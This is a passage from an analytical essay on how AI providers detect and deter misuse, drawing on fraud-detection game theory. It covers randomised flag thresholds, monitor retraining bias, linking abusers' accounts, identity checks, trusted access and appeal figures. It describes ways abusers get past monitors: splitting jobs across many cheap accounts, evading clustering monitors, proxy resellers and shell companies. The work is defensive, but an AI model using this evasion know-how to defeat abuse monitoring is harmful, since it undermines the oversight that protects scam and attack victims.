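The provider can also learn from the attempts. After 20 attempts at a 95% catch rate, it has about 19 flags, which together are much stronger evidence than a single flag. If it closes the account at the third flag and the abuser can't get another account, the chance that anything passes before the ban is only $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%. The formula overstates the danger from someone whose attempts the provider can connect, and may understate the danger from a skilled abuser who spreads attempts across accounts that seem unrelated.

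### Hiding the flag

A provider can also slow the abuser's learning by keeping the flag secret. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with a safeguard against using its Fable 5 model to help develop advanced language models. When the safeguard flagged a request, the model still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

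After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The blogger Simon Willison quoted its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. This makes sense, because an abuser who can find the edge of a safeguard will try to stay just outside it. The provider then has to widen the safeguard, which catches more innocent requests.

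Fable 5's visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology show how wide that margin can be. At launch, Anthropic called them "deliberately conservative" and tuned them for robustness first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones Fable 5 refused, but only 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Most users would have noticed much less, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer such questions. Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards, but acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research because requests in areas such as virology and toxicology went to a less capable model.

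Secrecy reduces that problem but creates another. An innocent user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, and has no reason to appeal. The provider also hears about fewer of its mistakes, because users can't report false flags they don't know about. Banning the user some time after the abuse is a reasonable compromise. The user finds out and can appeal, but can't easily work out which requests led to the ban.

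### Making the threshold unpredictable

The provider can instead tell users about flags but make the threshold hard to predict. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out when this is the defender's best strategy. In their game, a share $p$ of users are attackers. An attacker chooses an attack, gains its reward $r$, and loses $c_d$ if the defender flags it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty $c_{fa}$ for each false flag, weighted by how common innocent users are.

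In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps the reward even after a flag. They note that this assumption fits a malicious app that makes money until the app store removes it, but not spam, since a blocked email earns nothing. On an AI service, it fits a ban that comes after the abuser has the answers, but not a refusal.

A fixed threshold can't be an equilibrium in most cases. The attacker would stay just below it, and the defender would then want to move it. In equilibrium, the defender chooses the threshold at random. If the possible rewards in increasing order are $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the probability of setting the threshold at $r_i$ is

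$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

except at the ends of the range. An attacker who moves up from $r_{i-1}$ to $r_i$ gains $r_i - r_{i-1}$, but the chance of a flag rises by $\beta_i$, which costs exactly as much on average. The attacker therefore gains nothing by attacking harder. In this range, the attacker chooses each level of attack in proportion to how often innocent users behave the same way.

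In one of their examples, the defender counts each user's visits to a valuable server, up to 100. Innocent users average 20 visits, and a fifth of users are attackers. An attacker gains 1 per visit and loses 120 if flagged, while the defender loses 140 for each false flag. The formulas imply that the defender should never flag anyone with 23 visits or fewer. The defender should pick each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and flag nobody the remaining 36% of the time. An attacker who stops at 23 visits gains 23. An attacker who makes 83 visits has a 50% chance of being flagged, so they lose 60 on average and their average net gain is also 23.

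A fixed rule of flagging 24 or more visits would also limit the attacker to 23, but it would flag 19% of innocent users. The random threshold flags about 0.5% of them. It catches only about 2% of attackers, because most make few visits beyond 23, so its value is in deterring them, which requires a heavy penalty. If the penalty were only 20, an attacker who made all 100 visits would still profit by 80, even if the defender was certain to notice. A ban is a similarly light penalty for an abuser who can easily replace the account.

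The unpredictability still does some harm to innocent users. Two people who behave the same way may get different verdicts, which is hard to justify to the one who loses an account. When Dritsoula and colleagues raised the penalty for false flags, the defender shifted towards higher thresholds and the attacker gained more.

They also tested the value of a secret feature in a small example. The defender began to measure how many of a user's connections failed, as well as visits to the server. The defender did better while the attacker didn't know about the new measurement, but lost most, though not all, of that benefit once the attacker found out.

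Random thresholds are less suitable for immediate refusals. If the provider draws a new threshold for every request, an abuser can resend the same request until one gets through. If each try has a 5% chance, at least one of 20 tries will succeed 64% of the time, even though a fixed threshold might have blocked them all. A provider that wants to vary its refusals should therefore keep the same threshold for each user for a while.

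The threshold in the card-fraud simulation by Mead and colleagues likewise stayed the same for a number of cards before it changed. In one run, the fraudster had found the best sequence of payments by about the hundredth card, then lost the advantage when the threshold changed. This partly answers the question that Lowd and Meek left open, though only for a weak detector with three features.

Mead and colleagues did not measure how much the changes would harm genuine customers. The harm could be considerable, because lowering a threshold often adds more false flags than raising it by the same amount removes. Suppose three thresholds flag 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.3% of innocent sessions. A provider that uses each a third of the time flags 0.15% on average, 50% more than with the middle threshold alone. On a service with 10 million sessions, that is about 5,000 extra false flags.

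### Abuse that nobody reports

Unlike cardholders, victims of AI misuse seldom know which company to tell, so most abuse that the monitor misses still looks innocent in the provider's records.

Retraining on such records can make a monitor worse. Suppose 1,000 sessions share a certain pattern and half of them are abusive. If the monitor catches only 50 of the 500 abusive sessions, the other 450 enter the training data as innocent. Abuse then appears to make up 5% of sessions with this pattern instead of 50%. In general, if a share $s$ is abusive and the provider discovers a share $r$ of that abuse, the training data will show

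$$s\,r.$$

If the retrained monitor flags a pattern only when at least 10% of the sessions seem abusive, it will now miss this one. The provider will then find no new cases through its monitor, and the next training set may contain no recent examples of this kind of abuse. A test on confirmed cases would not reveal the problem, because the monitor found most of those cases and will keep doing well on the abuse it already catches.

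Feedback from users mainly helps providers correct false positives. OpenAI lets people appeal warnings, suspensions and closures, and Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its safeguards. This feedback is valuable, but it comes from people the provider has stopped, because abusers who got through have no reason to complain. A provider that adjusted its monitor only in response to such feedback would gradually make it more lenient, and some of the complaints would come from abusers.

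Tips from other companies, like the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to an account in Kenya, fill part of the gap. Providers can also create examples of abuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 labelled transcripts of AI agents, using a language model to write the agents' actions and many of the results of those actions. The labels are reliable because the researchers decided in advance which tasks were harmful. But Pramod and colleagues warn that nobody can list every harm in advance, so scores on their benchmark probably overstate real safety. Synthetic examples can help train a monitor to recognise abuse that researchers have thought of, but they do not show what abuse by the provider's own users goes undetected.

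### Checking the traffic that passed

To find out what its monitor misses, the provider has to review some of the traffic the monitor did not flag. Reviewing old AI sessions lets no additional abuse through, because those sessions have already passed, whereas approving suspicious card payments as a test can let more fraud through. The review does take staff time and intrude on the privacy of the users whose conversations are read.

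The purely random check of 10,000 sessions in the fourth view had only about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten abusive sessions that the monitor had missed. The provider can improve the odds by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily, then correcting for the uneven sample. If the chance of reviewing session $i$ is $\pi_i$, an unbiased estimate of the number of missed abusive sessions is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{found abusive}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

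Suppose eight of the ten missed sessions are among the 20,000 that came closest to a flag. Reviewing a random half of those 20,000 would find four of the eight on average. Because half the group is reviewed, each session found counts as two, which makes the estimate for this group right on average. This takes the same effort as the purely random check. The other two abusive sessions are among the nearly 10 million that the monitor rates as harmless. The provider should still sample a few of those, because the best-disguised abuse will be there, but measuring that abuse well would require an enormous sample.

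Audits take much less work once the provider has a pattern to check. In the earlier example, 450 of the 950 unflagged sessions with the suspicious pattern were abusive. Reviewing 100 of them at random would turn up about 47 abusive ones, enough to show that the training data were badly wrong. An investigator's hunch or an outside tip can therefore reveal much more than a single case if the provider uses it to choose what to audit.

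Abusers can split a job across sessions, so part of the audit should cover an account's whole recent history. For customers with zero data retention, the provider has no stored conversations to audit, so it has to rely on checks made at the time of each request or on customers willing to review their own traffic.

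## Can separate accounts be tied to one attacker?

A provider can deter or shut out a repeat abuser only if it recognises the same person on the next account. Account linkage is evidence that several accounts belong to one person or organisation. In the older forms of the game, this evidence was either unnecessary or already available. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer alters one email at a time, and the filter judges each email separately, whoever sent it. A card thief has a limited stock of stolen cards and may lose one with each failed test. A Spanish household keeps the same electricity meter for 15 years, so its records are already linked. But someone who misuses an AI service may hold hundreds of accounts and split a job among them.

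Suppose a job takes 100 requests, the classifier flags one in five as suspicious, and the provider closes an account at its third flag. An abuser with one account loses it after about 15 requests. With 50 accounts and two requests on each, no account can reach three flags, and the abuser finishes the job. Even partial linkage helps. If the provider can connect the accounts only in groups of ten, each group sends 20 requests, and about four of the five groups will reach a third flag.

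Real abusers do spread their work this thinly. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary user might send.

A classifier that has learned to recognise a tactic can recognise it on any account, so retraining depends least on linking accounts. Deterrence depends on it most, because losing one account out of 50 is hardly a penalty for an attacker.

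### Linking accounts by what they ask for

The requests from two accounts may connect them even if nothing in their registration details does. Magnet, the stateful monitor from the fourth view, adds up the sessions of a single user ID, so it needs another method to link an attacker's accounts first. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related activity across all accounts in live traffic.

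A language model first reads each request, along with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. The monitor sorts these embeddings into clusters. Each cluster $j$ has a centre $c_j$, and the monitor looks for the one most like the new text:

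$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle.$$

The product in brackets is larger when the two lists are more alike. If the best match is poor, the text starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the best-matching cluster, whose centre moves slightly towards the text.

The monitor keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster, without duplicates. A language model reads several of them together in a second review if a new request scores high, but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence. The evidence is enough when at least $k$ conversations each exceed a minimum score and the $k$ highest scores add up to more than a set total. With invented values of $k = 4$, a minimum of 0.4 and a total of 2, four conversations that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 would lead to a review, although none of them would attract attention alone. After the review,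 the monitor allows or refuses the new request.

Comparing each new request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service, so the system compares it only with the cluster centres, which are far fewer. The second review is slow, but few requests need it. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of a standard monitor.

### How much the clusters help

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several conversations. They hid the attacks among innocent conversations from public collections of coding and web sessions, and repeated the test five times with new innocent samples. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but judged each conversation separately. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

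| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the last two rows, the monitors have the same catch rate, but the stateful one interrupted fewer than half as many innocent conversations. It also stopped attacks sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps on the researchers' measure of time to detection, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor. That standard monitor caught only 68.3% of attacks, and the measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from the stateful monitor missing fewer attacks.

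The false flags are still a serious problem. On a service with 10 million sessions, a rate of 1.47% would mean 147,000 refusals. A real policy might produce fewer, because Brown and colleagues deliberately used a strict one that forbade exercises from hacking competitions. But the invented service in the first section had about 100,000 innocent sessions for every abusive one, a thousand times the highest ratio in this test.

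The ratio matters because the stateful monitor's advantage narrows when innocent traffic grows very large, as Brown and colleagues report. A likely reason is that innocent conversations also accumulate in the clusters. Suppose the second review starts when a cluster contains five moderately suspicious conversations, and one innocent conversation in 100 looks that suspicious. A cluster of 50 innocent conversations contains an average of 0.5 that look suspicious, so an attack that adds five stands out. A cluster of 500 contains an average of five without any attacker, which is enough to start the second review. The provider then has to raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or pay for many more reviews.

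### Attackers who reuse their own tricks

The simulated attackers did not adapt to the monitor, so Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of it for two months. The testers could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, and could start again under a new identity at any time. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs.

The testers found that related activity could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory so long that they caused false flags. The researchers changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once and to show the reviewing model only the most suspicious evidence.

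The monitor's designers had built it for jobs spread over many accounts, and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Testers who switched user IDs kept using variants of the same attack, and the variants landed near one another. The monitor flagged a harmful request more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

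A monitor like this one can therefore sometimes connect the flags from an abuser's repeated attempts across accounts without knowing who the person is. The abuser can make each attempt look different, but that takes more work and means giving up on approaches that nearly worked. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works very hard at disguise can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

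Similar requests also don't prove that accounts share an owner. Thirty students asking for help with the same security exercise may look much like one attacker with 30 accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when users can retry through accounts the service cannot link, monitoring requests alone could not provide strong protection while keeping false blocks low.

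### Links outside the conversation

Email addresses, payment cards and internet connections can link accounts whose requests look innocent. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play app's, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. But the vast majority of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse.

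Evidence that links accounts has its own base-rate problem, because the provider has to classify pairs of accounts. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a billion would still produce about 50,000 false links. Some innocent people are much more likely than that to look connected, such as colleagues in one office or relatives who share a payment card.

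The provider can reduce the number of false links by starting from accounts it has already banned. Comparing 1,000 banned accounts with 10 million others gives 10 billion pairs and, at the same error rate, about ten false links. Even then, it is safer to respond to a link by investigating or asking for identification than by banning the account automatically.

### The price of coming back

Where a provider can't recognise a returning abuser, it can still make each return expensive. If an account costs $c$ and a share $q$ of accounts last long enough to do the job, the abuser needs $1/q$ accounts on average and pays

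$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

If one account in 20 succeeds, an abuser needs 20 accounts on average, which cost $100 in total at $5 each and $1,000 at $50 each. Someone who expects to earn $500 from the job would go ahead at the lower price but not the higher one. About half of abusers will succeed within 14 accounts, while about one in ten will need 45 or more.

Linking accounts raises this cost even if the price of an account stays the same. Suppose the abuser buys accounts in batches of ten, and the provider recognises the whole batch and closes it after the first failed attempt. The abuser now loses ten accounts per failed attempt instead of one, so the expected cost at $5 each is also $1,000. To avoid this, the abuser has to buy and run every account separately, with its own connection and means of payment, which also costs money.

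Good data exist on one part of the price, the text-message codes that most online platforms use to check new accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, examines the market for these codes. The researchers developed the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track what vendors charge for a code on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

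| Country | One verification | Twenty verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |

The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". The researchers attribute the higher prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. These rules seem to help, but an abuser can usually avoid them by buying a number from another country. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept offering those for other countries.

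Quality also varies between vendors. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. At the average American price, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second, if buyers also pay for failed attempts. Much of the difference comes from the use of physical SIM cards, which are harder than virtual numbers for platforms to distinguish from a normal customer's phone. Blocking virtual numbers could therefore push abusers towards more expensive numbers.

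A paying AI customer needs a card as well as a phone number, and the provider may also ask for identification. On the payment platform that Tan and colleagues studied, new accounts sold for about $21 each, so 20 would cost about $420. No comparable index covers AI accounts, so nobody can say with much confidence where their prices fall in this range.

An abuser may not need an account with the developer, because unofficial sellers offer access to AI models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of 17 such sellers, found that some charge less than the developers do. One offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80% of the official price for input and 57% for output, but charged about seven times the official price for an older Gemini model. Only one of the 17 disclosed the company behind it. When an abuser buys through a seller, the seller bears the cost of returning after a ban and can spread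 it over all its customers. Sellers who open accounts with stolen cards, as Anthropic says many proxy services do, may not even pay for the model.

### Checking who the customer is

An identity check makes new accounts harder to get, because most people have only a few identity documents. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Somebody who signs up on behalf of an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Some checks are routine or required for particular capabilities. Others follow signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail these.

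An identity document helps link accounts only if the provider can recognise it when it is used again. The provider or its contractor therefore has to keep some record of everyone it has checked, and that record is also the main privacy risk. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to hold the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as during an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. It shares verification data when the law requires it, which is normal but could matter a lot to a journalist or dissident who uses Claude for sensitive work. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that the checks had already worried some users.

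Other people can't pass the check. Anthropic refuses expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital IDs, including driving licences on a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of honest users have no suitable document. Checking everyone on a service with 10 million users would exclude 100,000 of them, while checking only 10,000 suspicious accounts would exclude about 100. Selective checks are much less harmful to the public, but they miss abusers who don't already look suspicious.

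Abusers can also use somebody else's identity. A live selfie check makes a stolen passport scan less useful, but does not stop an abuser from paying a willing person to pass the check. The operator of the biology platform returned under new identities, although Anthropic does not say whether those accounts had gone through a document check. So an identity check seems to raise $c$, perhaps by a lot, without proving who is using the account.

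### Acting against the whole organisation

An organisation can change its accounts more easily than its staff, customers and projects. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to the organisation using them, then acts against all of that organisation's accounts at once. After the ban that sent Alibaba's traffic to a second pool of accounts, this approach would have required Anthropic to find that pool too.

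The method depends on uncovering connections that were deliberately hidden. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. Many legitimate resellers also specialise, so a provider would need more evidence than the choice of models before it blamed the parent company.

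Acting against an organisation also affects people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team that was developing software for attack drones, apparently for use by Russia. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Closing them all was sensible if the same people would otherwise have moved the project to one of those eight. At a university with thousands of researchers, closing every account would mostly punish people who knew nothing about the project.

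A provider might reasonably apply a ban more widely when the evidence points to the organisation's leadership than when it points to one employee. This rule requires an investigation, so it suits a few large operations better than thousands of small scams. It also relies on the organisation losing something it can't easily replace. The biology platform soon came back, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

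### Opening some capabilities only to vetted users

Under trusted access, the provider blocks a sensitive capability by default and opens it only to users it has vetted, instead of letting everyone use it and searching for the abusers. A banned laboratory can't buy a new approval for a few dollars, so it is more like the household with an electricity meter than a spammer. This makes penalties effective again. An unvetted new account is also worth much less to an abuser because it doesn't include the sensitive capability.

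Anthropic and OpenAI both use this system. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for biology and cybersecurity, only to organisations that pass one of two verification programmes, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work suffers from these safeguards to apply for an adjustment. The cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access since October 2026 and is open to anyone on a paid plan who qualifies, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*.

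OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. A subscription alone doesn't give access, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations that want to use its main models for biological work to describe themselves and what they plan to do.

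Anthropic uses its own cases to argue for trusted access in biology. The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a capable group seeking a weapon will say it is working on a vaccine. The people asking may not even know the real purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and to redesign toxins. Both projects had medical uses but could also have helped someone develop harmful agents. The biology classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked medical research as well as dangerous work. Since the request doesn't reveal the intent, Anthropic concludes that trusted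 access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

The first half of this argument is convincing. If an honest scientist and a weapons developer would send the same request, no amount of training on requests can separate them, so the provider has to learn something about the person or the institution. It is less clear that vetting would provide the necessary information. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and the toxin projects belonged to state-supported programmes. A check that only confirmed employment would have approved them, and an honest Biopreparat scientist would also have passed an interview about motives.

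Vetting would have stopped these people mainly because of where they worked, so the provider has to judge institutions and governments. It will then turn away some scientists whose work is harmless, since most of the research Anthropic found at institutions of adversarial states was ordinary civilian science. Anthropic would also keep classifiers for the most dangerous content and store conversations to look for misuse.

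Exclusion already harms some users in countries where the models are available. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited biologists and chemists to Opus models, because Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development. The access programme Anthropic was setting up with the US government had only just enrolled its first participants. Scientists in other fields may lose little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Independent researchers and small companies in biology probably lose the most, because they have the least paperwork to show and the least time to apply.

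Vetted accounts also become more attractive to steal. If a programme has 1,000 member organisations and each has a 1% chance per year of losing a key to a thief, the provider should expect about ten thefts a year, and more if it admits more members. Identity checks don't help, because the account belongs to the approved customer.

In such a case the provider has to notice that one account now has two users, which is the opposite of linking several accounts to one user. An AI provider that keeps enough history can compare each customer's current use with their past use, as NYNEX did to find cloned phones. Anthropic stores conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default, but eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until a new system can monitor conversations stored by the customer. Those customers' own staff may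 be the first to notice a thief.

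## Are the gains and losses like those of fraud?

People who run a monitor seldom know that a flagged user is an abuser, so they have to weigh the harm of acting against an innocent user and the harm of letting abuse through. A bank can estimate both from its own records. An AI provider can make a reasonable guess at the harm to innocent users, but often has very little evidence about the harm from missed abuse.

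### When a flag is worth acting on

Dalvi and colleagues based their rule for flagging on four values, one for each combination of verdict and truth. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is abusive, and let $u(+,-)$ be the value of flagging an innocent case, with the verdict first and the truth second. Flagging is worth $p\,u(+,+) + (1-p)\,u(+,-)$ on average, and passing is worth $p\,u(-,+) + (1-p)\,u(-,-)$. Flagging is better when the first amount is larger. Rearranged, this is the rule from the first view:

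$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{u(-,-) - u(+,-)}{u(+,+) - u(-,+)}.$$

The top of the fraction is what the operator loses by flagging an innocent case, the bottom is what it saves by flagging a harmful one, and only the ratio between them matters. For spam, Dalvi and colleagues thought false flags were much worse than misses, because losing a genuine email can be disastrous while one more spam email hardly matters. They valued a correct verdict at 1, a false flag at −10 and a miss at −1, which gives the threshold of 5.5 from the first view.

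Misuse of an AI service can do much more damage than a spam email. The table changes only the loss from a miss. The last column applies the rule to the invented monitor in the first section, which produced 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so the odds that a flag is correct are 0.009.

| Loss from missed abuse | Odds needed to act | Act at odds of 0.009? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | No |
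| 100 | 0.11 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | Yes |

The answer changes when the loss from missed abuse reaches about 1,220. A provider that estimated it at 1,000 would ignore the flags, and one that estimated it at 1,500 would act on all of them, but nobody can measure the harm that precisely.

Staged review makes the decision less sensitive to this number. In the first section, a second reviewer left 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, which raises the odds that a flag is correct to 0.81. A ban is then justified if a correct one saves just over 1.2 times what a false one loses. Finding those 81 abusive sessions takes 10,090 reviews, or about 125 per session. At $5 per review, that is roughly $620 per abusive session. The provider no longer has to punish 10,000 innocent users to stop the abuse, but it still has to judge whether stopping an abusive session is worth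 $620.

### What successful appeals say about false flags

Ban and appeal figures are the best public evidence on how often providers punish the wrong people. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and its figures for the next two half-years show a steep rise.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
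| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans increased almost eightfold and successful appeals almost 25-fold. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban as it banned more people, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the extra bans may have been easier to contest.

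If the only wrongly banned users in early 2026 were the 42,000 who won their appeals, 0.4% of the bans were mistakes. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably between the two, because innocent people have more reason to appeal but some will open an account elsewhere instead. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal. The European Commission reports that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions on online platforms in the EU through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. The comparison does not show that Anthropic is more accurate, because the EU decisions include deleted posts as well as closed accounts, and because Anthropic's reviewers could just be stricter.

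A ban can also be correct without stopping any abuse. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users risk a ban if they open an account from an unsupported location. Someone who did so to get help with homework would still count as an innocent user in the flagging rule. The appeal figures are therefore a poor guide to the odds that a banned user was dangerous.

They give even less information about the harm from each mistake, which could range from a lost afternoon for a student to lost customers for a company whose product runs on the model. Anthropic lets most individual customers export their data after a ban for misuse, which reduces the damage, but it does not promise to answer an appeal by a set date.

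### Who loses, and how much

Card fraud consists of a very large number of small losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, counts 3.78 million defrauded cards in 2025 and an average loss of £158. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts the average fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area at €76. When a bank scores a payment, it knows exactly how much money is at stake and can use that amount in its flagging rule, whereas a request to an AI model comes with no such figure.

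British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Elsewhere in Europe, cardholders and other payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and the share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Merchants can also lose money through chargebacks.

The gains and losses in electricity theft are also financial, and the company can bill the thief afterwards. The thief gains about as much as the company loses.

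Scams are larger and less evenly spread. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints that involved AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports, and the FBI thinks the true figures could be higher.

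Complaints are a poor sample of fraud, however. The FBI lists only $282 million of card and cheque fraud for 2025, whereas the US Federal Reserve counted more than $7 billion of card fraud alone in 2016. People usually report a stolen card to their bank instead. Someone who loses $50 to a scam may not report it at all, so the average loss in a complaint is probably much larger than the average loss to a scam. Victims also can't easily tell whether a scammer used AI, and even when they are right that one did, the scam might have worked without it.

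Who pays for a scam depends largely on the law. According to the EBA, users bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payment themselves. In Britain, new rules require banks to reimburse many of these victims, and 88% of the losses covered by the rules were reimbursed in the first year. In either case, an AI company whose model helped write the scam normally pays nothing, and may have earned a subscription fee. UK Finance similarly complains that social media and telephone companies profit from fraud while banks pay for it. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the bill, but the point about incentives is sound. A card issuer that refunds its customers saves its own money when it prevents fraud, whereas the losses an AI provider prevents would mostly have fallen on others.

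Illicit distillation is the main exception, because the provider is the victim. The provider loses very little from any one answer, but millions of answers together help a competitor build a better model, and the provider can't take them back. The more than 151 million exchanges that Alibaba collected may have been worth far more to it than the fees for them, but there is no invoice from which to calculate either side's gain or loss.

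| Abuse | Typical loss | Who bears it | Can it be undone? | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | £158 per card in Britain | Banks, merchants and cardholders | Mostly, with a refund | Goods or cash |
| Electricity theft | 3.7 megawatt-hours per case found by Spain's i-DE | The company and its paying customers | Mostly, by billing the thief | About what the company loses |
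| AI-related scams | About $40,000 per US complaint | Victims, or banks that must refund them | Sometimes | Most of what the victim loses |
| Illicit distillation | Almost nothing per answer, unknown in total | The provider | No | A better competing model |
| Severe biological or cyber harm | Usually nothing, occasionally enormous | The public | Mostly not | Military, political or criminal ends |

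The last row fits the fraud game worst, because a fine of twice the gain has no clear meaning for someone who wants to cause an epidemic, and a refund cannot undo the harm.

### When the average loss is a good guide

A bank can rely on its average loss because it has so many cases. Suppose the losses on individual cards varied so widely that their standard deviation was £1,580, ten times the British average. With $n$ cases and standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the average is

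$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1{,}580}{\sqrt{3{,}780{,}000}} \approx £0.81.$$

The bank would still know the average to within a pound or two, but it has to keep the figure up to date. The average loss per card was £410 in 2015, and criminals have since moved towards more numerous and smaller frauds. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of cases rose 44% while the total loss fell 11%. But this change took years, and the banks could see it in their data.

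Past averages are much less informative about disasters. Suppose a provider misses 10,000 abusive sessions a year, and each has a very small chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 billion.

| Chance of disaster per missed session | Expected loss per missed session | Chance of no disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 | 99% |

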